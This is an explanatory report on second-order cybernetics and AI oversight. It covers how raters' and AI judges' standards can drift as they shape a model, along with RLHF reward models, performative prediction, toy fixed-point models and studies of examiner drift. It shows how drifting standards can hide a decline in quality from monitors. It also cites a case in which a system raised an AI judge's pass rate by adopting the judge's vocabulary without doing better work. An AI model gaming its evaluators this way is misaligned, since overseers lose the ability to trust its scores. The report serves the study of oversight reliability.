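# Second-order cybernetics and overseers who are changed by the AI systems they oversee

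## Observers who are part of the system they observe

Cybernetics is the study of feedback and control, such as how a thermostat keeps a room near one temperature. First-order cybernetics describes such a system from outside. Second-order cybernetics, which developed between about 1967 and 1975, counts the observer as part of the system. The idea is relevant to the oversight of artificial intelligence because the judgements of people who check an AI system change the system, and its behaviour may then change how they judge. In this report, an "overseer" is any person, organisation or AI judge (a language model that scores another model's output) whose judgement determines whether an AI system's behaviour passes.

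A person who rates a language model's answers can help shape the model and then have her own standards changed by it. In a hypothetical case, a rater compares pairs of answers and picks the better one. In March she slightly favours answers that open with a short summary. The company trains the model on her choices and those of her colleagues, and by May nearly every answer opens with a summary. When she then sees an answer without one, she rejects it because it looks unfinished, though in March she would hardly have noticed. Her rejection goes into the next round of training. She could instead have grown sick of summaries and started to reward answers without them, and the model would still have helped change her standard.

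### The thermostat and its dial

Heinz von Foerster (1991), in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, described the basic arrangement of feedback. Something that acts, such as a motor or a muscle, connects to a sensor, and the sensor's signals act back on the motor or muscle. A room thermostat is the textbook example. It turns the boiler on when the room falls below the set temperature, say 20 degrees, and turns it off when the room has warmed back up to 20. A first-order account includes only a controller, the thing it controls, and a goal that somebody outside the system has chosen.

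In *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (2004), the British cybernetician Ranulph Glanville asked what makes a thermostat's switch turn on and off. Heat from the boiler does, so the switch and the boiler control each other, and "controller" is only a role that an onlooker assigns to one of them. Glanville argued that earlier cyberneticians, who constantly discussed circularity, missed this because they thought in terms of energy. The signal that returns to the observer carries so little energy that they treated its effect on the observer as zero.

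The example shows a little less than it seems to. Heat from the boiler flips the switch but doesn't move the dial. The setting stays at 20 degrees however often the boiler fires, so an engineer could accept everything Glanville wrote about the circle and carry on as before. But if someone lives in the room, the heating can influence its own target. After a winter at 22 degrees, 20 feels cold to her, so she turns the dial up. The rater's case is of this kind, because the model's answers changed the standard behind her verdicts as well as triggering them.

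### Mead, von Foerster and Pask

The anthropologist Margaret Mead took part in the Macy Foundation conferences, which began in 1946 and started cybernetics. In 1967 she gave the keynote address at the first symposium of the American Society for Cybernetics. The text came out in 1968, and many accounts, including Glanville's, date the address to that year.

Mead ended by asking her audience to apply cybernetics to their own society. In the closing passage, which the American Society for Cybernetics (2010) has reproduced, she asked how many members the new society wanted, which groups they should come from, and whether it should plan for its own death in ten years. "Why can't we look at this society systematically as a system", she said. She had suggested the same idea in Atlanta in 1955 to the founders of a society for general systems theory, a neighbouring field. They laughed, and Ben Sweeting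 (2025), in *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes*, quotes her memory of the reply: "You mean, that we should think about ourselves?"

Mead gave the talk no title. According to Sweeting, who has worked in her archive, von Foerster supplied "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" while editing the proceedings, because she was away on fieldwork and he could not reach her. Glanville says that von Foerster gave her both the title and the briefing beforehand. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who was in the audience, recalled her calling for a cybernetics of cybernetics that includes the cyberneticians. However, he said this in an interview fifty years after the event, published in Krippendorff and Pooley's *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff* (2023), and the printed title may well have influenced his memory.

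The dispute over the title matters a little because Mead and von Foerster had different interests. Mead was talking about organisations, including how a society grows, who gets in and how it affects the world around it. Von Foerster was interested in how a single observer comes to know anything. Sweeting judges Mead's proposal broader and more practical. Both are useful for AI oversight. Mead's version fits a company that writes its own safety rules, while a rater comparing two answers alone is closer to what von Foerster had in mind.

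In a 1976 conversation with Mead, his former wife, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used a diagram to explain the common ground. An engineer draws a box, marks its inputs and outputs, and stands outside it, whereas Bateson and Mead placed themselves inside. Bateson said that the lines around the box are only conceptual and that "you are part of the bigger circuit".

Von Foerster defined first-order cybernetics as the study of systems that someone observes, and the second-order kind as the study of systems that do the observing. Bernard Scott (2004), in *Second-order Cybernetics*, dates the distinction to 1974 and describes its origin in the Biological Computer Laboratory, which von Foerster founded at the University of Illinois in 1958. In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, a short, informal talk, von Foerster (1979) paired his definition with one by the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, in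 which an observer can enter a system by stipulating either the system's purpose or her own.

In a rater's job, "This model should give accurate and helpful answers" stipulates the model's purpose, while "I am here to catch errors" or "I am here to get through two hundred pairs before lunch" stipulates the rater's. A first-order description has to include only the model's purpose. Von Foerster wanted the observer's purpose included too, for a moral reason: if observers don't set their own purpose, someone else will set it for them, and they will have the excuse that they were obeying orders. He didn't discuss in that passage whether the observed system could change the observer's purpose, but a description that omits this purpose can't record such a change.

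### Von Foerster's case against objectivity

The 1979 talk starts from a sentence by the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, "Anything said is said by an observer." Von Foerster added that anything said is also said *to* an observer. Two observers who share a language form a small society, and he thought the urgent problems of the day were social. He believed people were bad at solving these problems and, worse, bad at perceiving them. He traced the failure to perceive them to two habits. One is the demand for explanation by cause or deduction, which leads people to overlook whatever they cannot explain. The other is objectivity, which he defined strictly as the rule that "the properties of the observer shall not enter the description of his observations."

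Von Foerster objected that an observer must at least have the ability to observe and to describe, and that without these properties no description is possible. He therefore called the rule that excludes the observer's properties from descriptions nonsense. He didn't conclude that everything is subjective, because he argued that the negation of a nonsensical statement is also nonsense. Instead he proposed a new question, "What are the properties of an observer?", and admitted the awkwardness that whoever answers it is also an observer. Logicians had long tried to outlaw statements that refer to themselves, because of paradoxes like "I am a liar". Von Foerster replied that mathematicians had by then found ways to handle self-reference, and he cited a calculus by the biologist Francisco Varela.

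His example was obscenity. He said that the judges of the Supreme Court occasionally try to list the properties that make an object or an act obscene. But a man who calls a painting obscene reveals a good deal about himself and hardly anything about the painting, so the judges' list will describe the judges.

This argument is persuasive about obscenity but claims too much about observation in general. A thermometer's properties also affect every reading, yet its owner can still learn something about the room from it. Observers can therefore keep a good deal of objectivity even though they always have properties of their own. Checking whether a chatbot's answer contains a wrong date is more like reading a thermometer, while judging whether its tone is condescending is more like judging whether a painting is obscene. Raters have to do both, often in a single score.

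The blind spot is the part of the talk that carries over best. Each eye has a small region that registers nothing, where the optic nerve leaves the retina, yet nobody sees a dark patch there. Von Foerster said "we do not see that we do not see" and called this a second order deficiency, a failure that the person who has it can't see. The rater in May is in that position. Her verdict on the answer without a summary feels the same to her as her verdicts did in March. Looking harder at the answer won't help, because the change is in her. She would need outside evidence, such as a record of her earlier choices.

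In the 1991 lecture, von Foerster came closest to saying that observers change. He asked his audience to choose whether to see themselves as apart from the universe, looking at it through a peephole, or as part of it, so that "whenever I act, I'm changing myself and the universe as well". He thought that neither proof nor evidence could decide this question, so people must choose an answer. That choice is a poor basis for any claim about what raters do. Whether a rater's standard moved between March and May is a factual question, and it may not have moved.

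In *Cybernetics's Reflexive Turns*, Krippendorff (2008) identified a different weakness. He argued that von Foerster attacked objectivity but still kept part of the older view of science, because his observer only describes, and a description isn't supposed to act on what it describes. Living things, for example, went on as before when Maturana and Varela coined a new term for how they maintain themselves. Krippendorff preferred the word "participant". His model was the psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who treated the machines he experimented on as closed boxes, acted on them, and accepted that he could know only what followed from his own actions. A rater is a participant in this sense because her score, which looks like a description of an answer, goes into the training data.

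### Who oversees an AI system

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using a vast amount of writing. This gives the model wide abilities but no particular tendency to be helpful or safe. Many developers then shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a multi-stage process that trains the model towards outputs that people are predicted to prefer.

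Raters score single answers or, more often, compare two answers to the same request. There can never be enough raters to judge every answer during training, so the company fits a reward model, a second model that stands in for them by predicting their choices. A common recipe gives each answer a numerical score *r* and sets the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

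If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50 percent, and if A leads by 2 points, it is about 88 percent. The company adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. Then it trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

That formula doesn't account for when a choice was made, so it treats a rater's choices in March and May as two measurements of one fixed preference. If her standard changed in between, the fit produces a compromise between the old and new standards, and the difference shows up as noise. Collecting fresh comparisons for each round of training avoids this averaging, but the training then follows any change in her standard.

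Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers also use AI judges, which score answers against written criteria. An AI judge doesn't get tired or bored, but it can change if the developer replaces it with a newer version or trains it on new examples. Companies also run their own safety tests before a release. Staff try to get dangerous help out of the model, measure its abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, and compare the results with limits in a written policy. The same company usually wrote the policy and can rewrite it. Outside evaluators, such as government institutes, non-profit groups and contractors, also test models, often with access that the company grants. The timescales of this oversight range from about a minute for a rater's verdict to perhaps a year between revisions of a company's policy.

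### Oversight as a control loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses cybernetics to describe oversight. The paper followed a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany and was written with high-risk uses such as medicine in mind. It separates a task layer, where an AI system does or assists with a job, from an oversight layer, where people watch over that job. The overseers monitor the task layer, assess what they find against the goals of oversight, decide, and intervene. The intervention changes the task layer, which gives them new things to monitor.

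One example from Gaube and colleagues is a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist who notices a false alarm overrides it. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance. If a pattern of errors emerges, a committee can restrict the tool to certain patients. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from slower work that recalibrates or retrains the system, and from enforcement of regulations and contracts.

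Some researchers treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds or spot tumours, describes an observer with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well she tells a faulty output from a good one. The criterion is how much evidence she requires before she acts. Months of work with a tool that is nearly always right could plausibly lower her sensitivity, through lack of practice, or raise her criterion, through trust. Either way she would override the tool less often, and someone who counted only her overrides couldn't tell which had happened, or whether the tool had improved.

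The loop that Gaube and colleagues describe has no step in which the overseer's goals change. The overseer intervenes in the task, receives information back, and assesses it against the same goals as before. In the hospital example, safety officers check the tool for drift, but nobody is assigned to check whether the officers themselves have drifted.

The paper recognizes that overseers can be changed by the AI systems they oversee. It notes that prior beliefs and experience shape how people read cues, and that targets for speed can reward quick acceptance. It describes as a central dilemma that using AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it, and it calls for methods of checking whether oversight still works. But it lists these influences and challenges separately from the loop instead of including them in it. That is a sensible choice for someone designing a hospital's procedures,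 since it is hard to design anything if every part may change. As a result, the model describes how overseers affect AI systems much better than how AI systems affect overseers.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of observers inside systems tend to conflate three claims: that observers have properties, that observing a system changes it, and that the system changes its observer. Each can be true without the others, and each requires its own kind of evidence.

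Von Foerster's 1979 argument supports the claim that observers have properties. Two raters can look at the same pair of answers and choose differently, perhaps because one used to be a nurse and the other a copy-editor, without either of them changing over time. A company can show this by giving the same items to several raters and counting the disagreements. A rater with a peculiar but steady taste can do real harm even if the model hasn't changed her, because training copies her taste into the model.

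The idea that observing something changes it is familiar from physics. Krippendorff mentions Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which nobody can determine both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly. In AI oversight, such an effect is often intended, because raters' verdicts are used to change the model. It can also be a nuisance, if a model behaves differently in a test than in ordinary use. The evidence for such effects comes from comparing the model with and without the observation, and the rater may not have changed at all.

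Glanville defined the second-order observer as inside the system and affected by it, whereas older cybernetics considered only the observer's effect on the observed. To test for such an effect in the invented case, someone could put a pair from March back into the rater's pile in May, without telling her, and see whether she chose the same answer. One changed choice would prove little, since people are inconsistent from day to day. A steady shift over many pairs would show that her judgment had changed, but not that the model had changed it. She might have been tired, or her employer might have sent new instructions. The best comparison is with raters who worked through the same weeks under the same instructions but graded something else.

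Few studies of any kind of judge meet that standard, and evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Disagreement among raters doesn't show that any of them has changed. A model's winning more approval each month doesn't show this either, since the model may have improved while its judges stayed the same. If verdicts do change the model and the model's answers do change the judge, the two effects form a loop. The pair may then drift for a long time or settle at a fixed point, a state that the loop reproduces once it gets there.

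## A simple model of how overseer and AI system adjust to each other

In a simple arithmetic model of an overseer and an AI system that adjust to each other, the overseer's scores can hold steady while the quality of the system's work rises or falls. The two can also reach complete agreement with no sign of which of them changed. The model shows what would follow if the overseer's standards shifted in a certain way, and which records could never be used to detect the shift. It isn't evidence about real raters.

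### Fixed points and von Foerster's objects

Halving 4 and adding one gives 3. Repeating this on each result gives 2.5, 2.25, 2.125, and so on towards 2. Starting from 1 gives 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which also approach 2. Mathematicians call a process that keeps applying an operation to its own result a recursion, and 2 is the fixed point of this one because the operation leaves it unchanged.

This example appears in a short paper on perception that von Foerster presented in Geneva in 1976, for the psychologist Jean Piaget's eightieth birthday, and reprinted in *Understanding Understanding* (2003). A creature's movements change what it senses, and its sensations change how it moves, so each observation results from an operation on the one before. Von Foerster wrote this as obs₁ = COORD(obs₀), then obs₂ = COORD(obs₁), and so on, where COORD stands for all the creature's coordination. When he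 let the number of steps grow without limit, the first observation dropped out of the formula, and whatever remained had to satisfy obs = COORD(obs). He called such values eigenvalues, or eigenbehaviors if they are stable ways of behaving, from the German *eigen*, "own".

He concluded that the things people call objects are tokens for eigenbehaviors. When a person lifts a cup, turns it and drinks from it, her sensations keep changing, and "cup" is her word for what stays constant. The mathematician Louis Kauffman, in *Eigenform*, shortened the idea to O(A) = A, meaning that an observer O acts on A and gets A back. Kauffman didn't think this abolished the reality behind objects. Nobody can walk through a brick wall by thinking about it differently, but a neutrino can pass through it, so the wall's solidity depends partly on what hits it.

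In AI oversight, the "object" could be an idea such as "a good answer". In the hypothetical case, the idea that good answers open with a summary would be a state that the rater and the model keep reproducing, though by May she would take it as a fact about answers.

A recursion can also have several fixed points, or none. Von Foerster's example was the sentence "This sentence has … letters", which is true if the gap contains "thirty-one" and also if it contains "thirty-three". No number works in "This sentence is composed of … letters". He also gave an operation whose results alternate between about 2.45 and 0.46, each producing the other. He used it to illustrate two observers whose stable behaviours generate one another.

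### A standard that follows quality

The next example is an illustration with invented numbers. A rater scores answers by how far they exceed what she has come to expect, so her score is quality minus standard. Quality rises by *g* each round. She also moves her standard each round, by a fraction *a* of the gap between it and the quality she has just seen. This makes her standard a running average of past quality, with the most recent rounds counting most. The score then follows a recursion:

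new score = (1 − *a*) × old score + *g*

If *a* is between 0 and 2, the score settles at *g*/*a*. With *g* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, each new score is half the old one plus 1, which is von Foerster's operation, and the score settles at 2. If quality instead falls by 1 each round, the score settles at −2.

| Round | Rising quality | Standard | Score | Falling quality | Standard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
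| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 51 | 50 | 1 | 49 | 50 | −1 |
| 2 | 52 | 50.5 | 1.5 | 48 | 49.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 53 | 51.25 | 1.75 | 47 | 48.75 | −1.75 |
| 20 | 70 | 68 | 2 | 30 | 32 | −2 |

A manager who saw only the scores for rising quality would think that the model had improved for a few rounds and then stalled. If quality fell from 50 to 30, the manager would see a rater who was mildly disappointed, always by the same amount. A rule that halts a release when the score falls below −3 would never halt one.

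The score in this example ends up measuring how fast quality changes rather than how high it is. If quality stops rising after round 20 and stays at 70, the score falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5 and on toward zero, which looks like deterioration. A drop of 10 points in a single round takes a score of zero to −10, which anyone would notice. But if quality loses the same 10 points over 100 rounds, the score settles at −0.2, which ordinary disagreement among raters could easily hide.

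A steady score of 2 could also come from slow improvement and a standard that adjusts slowly (*g* = 0.1, *a* = 0.05), or from no improvement and a fixed standard 2 points below the model's quality. Someone who knows only the score can't tell these cases apart.

Some parts of real oversight have a fixed standard, at least for a while. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that in RLHF the reward model stays frozen while it serves as the target. Within one round of training, *a* is therefore zero, and any drift in the raters reaches the AI system in steps, each time the company fits a new reward model.

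### When both sides move

Quality in the first example rose or fell regardless of what the rater thought. In the second illustration, training moves the model towards her standard. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and records how thoroughly an answer cites its sources. The model starts at *m*₀ = 0 and the rater's standard at *s*₀ = 10. Each round, the model moves a fraction *b* of the way towards the standard, and the standard moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the model:

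new *m* = *m* + *b*(*s* − *m*)

new *s* = *s* + *a*(*m* − *s*)

Subtracting one line from the other shows that each round multiplies the gap by 1 − *a* − *b*. The gap therefore shrinks to nothing whenever *a* + *b* lies between 0 and 2. To find where the two meet, consider the quantity *am* + *bs*. In each round its first part grows by *ab* times the gap and its second part shrinks by the same amount, so the total never changes. At the meeting point *m* and *s* are equal, and both must be

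(*a*·*m*₀ + *b*·*s*₀) / (*a* + *b*)

If the rater moves slowly and the model quickly (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.4), they meet at 8, and training has brought the model most of the way to what the rater originally wanted. If the speeds are swapped (*a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.1), they meet at 2, and the rater has learned to accept answers with hardly any sources. After one round, the model is at 4 and the standard at 9 in the first case, while the model is at 1 and the standard at 6 in the second. The gap is 5 in both cases, then 2.5, then 1.25, so a complete history of the disagreement between rater and model would be identical.

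Rising approval therefore can't show whether the overseer, the AI system or both have changed. Finding out requires a measurement that neither has influenced. One example is an anchor set, a batch of fixed answers with fixed reference scores. The overseer scores the same answers again later, and the new scores are compared with the reference scores.

The meeting point depends only on the ratio of the two speeds. A standard that moves by 1 percent of the gap per round still ends up at 2 if the model moves by a quarter of a percent. A company therefore needs to know that its raters change slowly compared with the model, not just that they change slowly.

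Every state in which the model and the standard agree is a fixed point, so if an accident pushes both from 8 to 7, nothing pushes them back. A badly worded instruction or an unusual batch of answers therefore has a permanent effect, and many such accidents can add up to a long drift during which the two sides never disagree by much. This contradicts von Foerster's claim that fixed points are always separate from one another. He argued that a small disturbance either dies out or carries the system to another fixed point.

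A score can also rise when neither quality nor the standard has changed. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that a change to a system's prompt raised one of an AI judge's pass rates from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The judge was checking the reasons the system gave, and the new prompt had made the system adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Wahi distinguishes this adaptation to a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, in which people also revise the evaluator in response. Both can produce the same rise in scores, but a defence against one may not work against the other.

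### Performative prediction

In *Reflexivity and Eigenform*, Kauffman gives the example of people who theorise about a market. Once they publish, their theories influence traders' decisions and so become part of the market. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a mathematical theory of this kind of feedback in machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, when a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges her more interest, and the higher payments make her more likely to default.

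Textbook machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replaced that source with a distribution map, a rule that pairs each possible model with the data that would appear if someone deployed it. People commonly cope with shifting data by retraining, which means fitting a model, deploying it, collecting the resulting data, and fitting again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about returns the same model, which makes it a fixed point of retraining. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is measured on the data it brings about.

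Stable and optimal models can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues showed with a biased coin. The coin's chance of heads depends on the forecast and on a visible feature *x*, which is +1 or −1. The model forecasts a chance of ½ + *θx*, and the true chance is ½ + *μx* + *εθx*, where *μ* is the bias the coin would have anyway and *ε* is the influence of the forecast. Retraining replaces *θ* with *μ* + *εθ*, the same type of recursion as halving and adding one. *θ* settles at *μ*/(1 − *ε*), whereas its optimal value is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*).

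If *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2, these values are 0.25 and 0.33. When *x* is +1, the stable model forecasts a 75 percent chance of heads, and heads comes up 75 percent of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83 percent, and heads comes up 77 percent of the time. The optimal model's forecast is further from the true probability, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Similarly, a model could predict a rater's choices better by making her more predictable, although ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for this because each round treats the current data as fixed.

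Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

In this general condition, *ε* is the furthest that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The number *γ* measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best fit, and *β* limits how much the slope of the error can change when the data or the model changes slightly. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*, and the condition requires this factor to be below one.

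Without the condition, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above one half and 1 whenever it is below, so retraining jumps between 1 and 0 forever. They also simulated a bank whose loan applicants adjust details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better rating. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the model, and diverged when they responded very strongly.

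The theory assumes a fixed distribution map, so it doesn't cover a rater whose standard changes. Perdomo and colleagues require a model to produce the same data whenever it is deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes a basic version in which the environment reacts to every model as if it were the first. The rater doesn't meet this assumption, because she would judge the same answer differently in March and in May.

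The theory also assumes a fixed measure of error. A bank can check its forecasts against actual defaults, and the definition of a default doesn't change between March and May. A company that predicts a rater's verdicts checks its predictions against the verdicts themselves. If her standard has changed, a reward model can predict the new verdicts perfectly and the company will see no error. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but also showed that such predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a loop has settled into a good state.

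### Recent models with more moving parts

Several extensions from 2026 relax the assumption of a fixed response. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) mixes data that respond to the model with data that change for outside reasons, so the stable point drifts and retraining has to follow it. If at least half of the data always come from outside, the model's influence can be twice as strong before the convergence guarantee fails. But the total shortfall can grow with the distance that the stable point moves. Raters' standards can also change for reasons unrelated to the model.

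Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reached a more hopeful result. He assumed that the outcome combines the model's own influence with a "stable signal", some part of the outcome that the model can't affect, such as the real quality of a video. Retraining then follows the recursion

new prediction = *α* × stable signal + *β* × old prediction

If clicks depend 90 percent on where a platform ranks a video and only 10 percent on its quality, repeated retraining still brings the platform's predictions into line with quality, but slowly. The gap between them shrinks by a tenth each round, so about an eighth of it is left after 20 rounds. Hardt showed that when the influence of ranking is too strong for retraining alone to correct, penalizing large predictions or rescaling them after each round still recovers the right ranking.

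Hardt also found a way to measure the strength of the feedback from two consecutive updates, by dividing the second change by the first. In von Foerster's sequence 4, 3, 2.5, the changes are −1 and −0.5, and their ratio of 0.5 is the halving in the rule. This method works only while the response stays the same, which it normally doesn't for a rater whose standard is moving. Hardt proved that if the response varies over time, the ratio mixes the feedback with the variation, and no one can separate them without further assumptions.

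*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published match to the second illustration. In its model, users pick their favourites from a generator's output, developers train the next generator on those picks, and the users' preference then moves towards the average of what the new generator produces. Without outside data, the generator can collapse onto a single kind of item, and the starting point determines which kind. With enough reference data in every round, the system reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point.

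Wei and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round the generator made 10,000 images, and a formula that stood in for the users selected 5,000 of them. When the initial preference was for airplanes, their share rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds, and when it was for cats, cats became the dominant class. When 90 percent of the training data came from the original balanced collection, all ten classes kept roughly equal shares with either initial preference.

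The experiment provides less evidence about changing tastes than the paper's title suggests. It involved no people, and the simulated preference pointed entirely at airplanes from the beginning. That preference moved only 1 percent of the way towards the generator's average in each round, so nearly all the change was in the generator. The run mostly shows a model amplifying an existing taste. At the settings used, the mathematical guarantee requires the share of generated data to be below about one part in ten billion, whereas the stable runs used 10 percent. Wei and colleagues describe their constants as worst-case, and reference data clearly helped in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish how much of it a real system would need.

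Other work addresses responses that jump, such as pass-or-fail verdicts. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops all conditions on the distribution map by letting an institution choose at random among several models. In the example that jumps between 0 and 1, the institution could forecast 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half, and no single forecast would do much better on the resulting data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds stable points under similarly weak conditions with exponentially fewer deployments, which matters if each deployment is a product release.

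### What these models leave out

Both illustrations and the model of Wei and colleagues have a single standard, but real companies employ many raters, who disagree and influence one another. Having several standards may protect against collapse. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) finds that a generator retrained on data selected by several different preferences keeps its variety. Having several models can complicate matters. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies models that train on each other's output, where data that people selected for one model can affect how well another matches its own users' preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how social networks and differences between people affect the outcome in whole populations. None of these papers gives a simple formula for where a team of fifty raters and one model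 would meet.

The simple model also leaves out deliberate revision. In the illustrations, the standard shifts automatically by the same fraction every round, but real overseers also rewrite their guidelines. If raters discover that an AI system has been inventing its citations, they may start to demand a working link for every claim. They may also drop a demand because they realise it was silly. Dropping a silly demand and giving up on a sensible one change *s* in the same way, so we need a separate argument to decide whether the new standard is worse.

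The second illustration also has no evidence from outside the loop, and adding some changes the result. Suppose the standard moves as before, with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1, but outside evidence also pulls it 5 percent of the way back towards 10 each round. This evidence might come from checking answers against the world, or from new raters who have never seen the model. Agreement at 2 is then no longer a fixed point, and the only one is at 10.

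But the recovery is slow. The standard falls from 10 to just under 3 within six rounds, then starts to rise, and takes about 75 more rounds to make up half of the remaining distance. A company that retrains its model four times a year would need almost two decades for that. New raters would provide the pull only if they hadn't already got used to similar models elsewhere, and checks against the world would provide it only on matters of fact.

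## How raters' strictness and criteria shift as they grade

The best evidence on whether real graders' standards shift comes from examinations, where one examiner may mark dozens of candidates in a row against the same written scheme. Exams have only half of the feedback loop, since an examiner's marks don't retrain the candidates who come next, and the studies below didn't involve AI. But they measure how far a standard can shift within a day or over several years, which nobody has yet done for paid raters of AI systems.

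A rater's standard can change in two ways. In severity drift, she becomes stricter or more lenient toward work of the same quality. For example, an essay marker might score essays a point lower after lunch than she would have before it. In criteria drift, seeing the work changes what she counts as good or bad. The marker might start to care about handwriting after reading a run of illegible scripts.

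### Strict examiners and weak candidates

Exam statisticians often use the many-facet Rasch model to separate an examiner's strictness from a candidate's ability. It compares the probability of each score, *P*ₖ, with the probability of the score just below it:

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *β* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

Here *θ* is the candidate's ability, *β* is the difficulty of the exam item, and *α* is the examiner's severity. The last term, *τ*ₖ, is the difficulty of moving from one score to the next, which may be greater from 4 to 5 than from 2 to 3.

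If *θ* is 1 and the other terms are zero, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher of the two scores, a 73 percent chance. If the examiner becomes stricter by 0.5, the chance falls to 62 percent. A candidate weaker by 0.5 would cause the same fall, so a stricter examiner has the same effect on the scores as a run of weaker candidates. Statisticians can separate the two only if something connects the scores, such as several examiners marking the same scripts or each examiner receiving scripts in random order.

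The basic model gives an examiner one severity for the whole exam. A later version gives her a severity for each day or session, and treats today's as yesterday's plus a random step:

*α*ₜ = *α*ₜ₋₁ + random step of typical size *σ*

Each examiner has her own *σ*, which is close to zero if her strictness is steady and large if it wanders. Linking the days helps when an examiner marks only a few scripts a day, because yesterday's scores then give some information about today's severity. The steps have no preferred direction, so this model can record a drift but can't explain it. It doesn't include the pull towards recent quality from the earlier illustration, in which a rater's standard follows what she sees.

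The Rasch formula resembles the one that predicts which of two AI answers a rater will prefer, except that the rater's severity cancels out in the comparison. If she takes half a point off both answers, the gap between them stays the same. Severity drift therefore affects scores and pass-or-fail verdicts but not pure comparisons. Criteria drift can affect comparisons too. A rater who has begun to insist on opening summaries will choose differently between an answer that has one and an answer that doesn't.

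### The same performance, early and late

If an examiner's scores fall in the afternoon, the afternoon's candidates may simply have been worse. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, avoided this problem by comparing scores for identical performances at different points in an exam. Third-year medical students at Keele University rotated through short stations, each with an examiner who scored a clinical task. Researchers had filmed a few volunteers, and participating examiners scored the films on tablets between live candidates. Some examiners saw films A and B early and C and D late, while others saw them the other way round.

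Station scores could range from 6 to 27. In 157 scorings by 38 examiners, the films averaged 19.9 when they were among the first eight performances and 18.6 when they came later. The difference of 1.3 points is 0.35 of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.35), a small effect by the usual convention. It could still matter to a student near the pass mark, since almost a quarter of all performances in the exam were within 1.3 points of it.

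Yeates and colleagues also looked for a contrast effect, in which a performance scores lower after strong ones and higher after weak ones, but found none. Films averaged 19.5 after better performances and 18.9 after worse ones. This difference could easily be chance, and it is the opposite of what a contrast effect would produce.

The evidence for drift is weaker than one might expect from the study's design. In an analysis of all the exam's scores, live and filmed, scores fell by only 0.06 points per candidate, or about half a point over eight candidates, and that too could be chance. Yeates and colleagues suspect that large differences between live students hid a small drift, but they call their finding somewhat tentative. The examiners also knew when they were switching to a film. That might have changed how they scored films in general, though it's hard to see why it would lower the later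 scores more than the earlier ones.

Earlier research, as Yeates and colleagues summarize it, is less consistent than any single study suggests. Three experiments had found contrast effects of about 0.6 of a standard deviation. What an examiner had just seen explained 24 percent of the variation in scores, while the examiner's general strictness explained 18 percent. But those experiments studied workplace assessments, where examiners must also diagnose patients and keep them safe. In the Keele exam, the preceding performances differed from the film by only about 3 points on average, which may have been too little to produce a contrast effect.

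Scores have drifted both up and down during exams. In one ten-station exam, they rose by 0.88 percent per station, so a student gained almost 9 percent at a station by taking it last instead of first. In another exam, they fell by 0.14 percent per station, and the first and last groups differed by 3.27 percent. A third study found no general drift and a clear decline at only one of twelve stations. None of the three studies repeated the same performance, so the students may have changed instead of the examiners.

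*The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* (Chong, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) reviewed this literature and found that researchers had blamed tiredness for both patterns. Tired examiners might become harsher, or they might miss mistakes and become more generous. Because tiredness could explain either result, it is not much use for predicting how a tired rater would grade AI answers.

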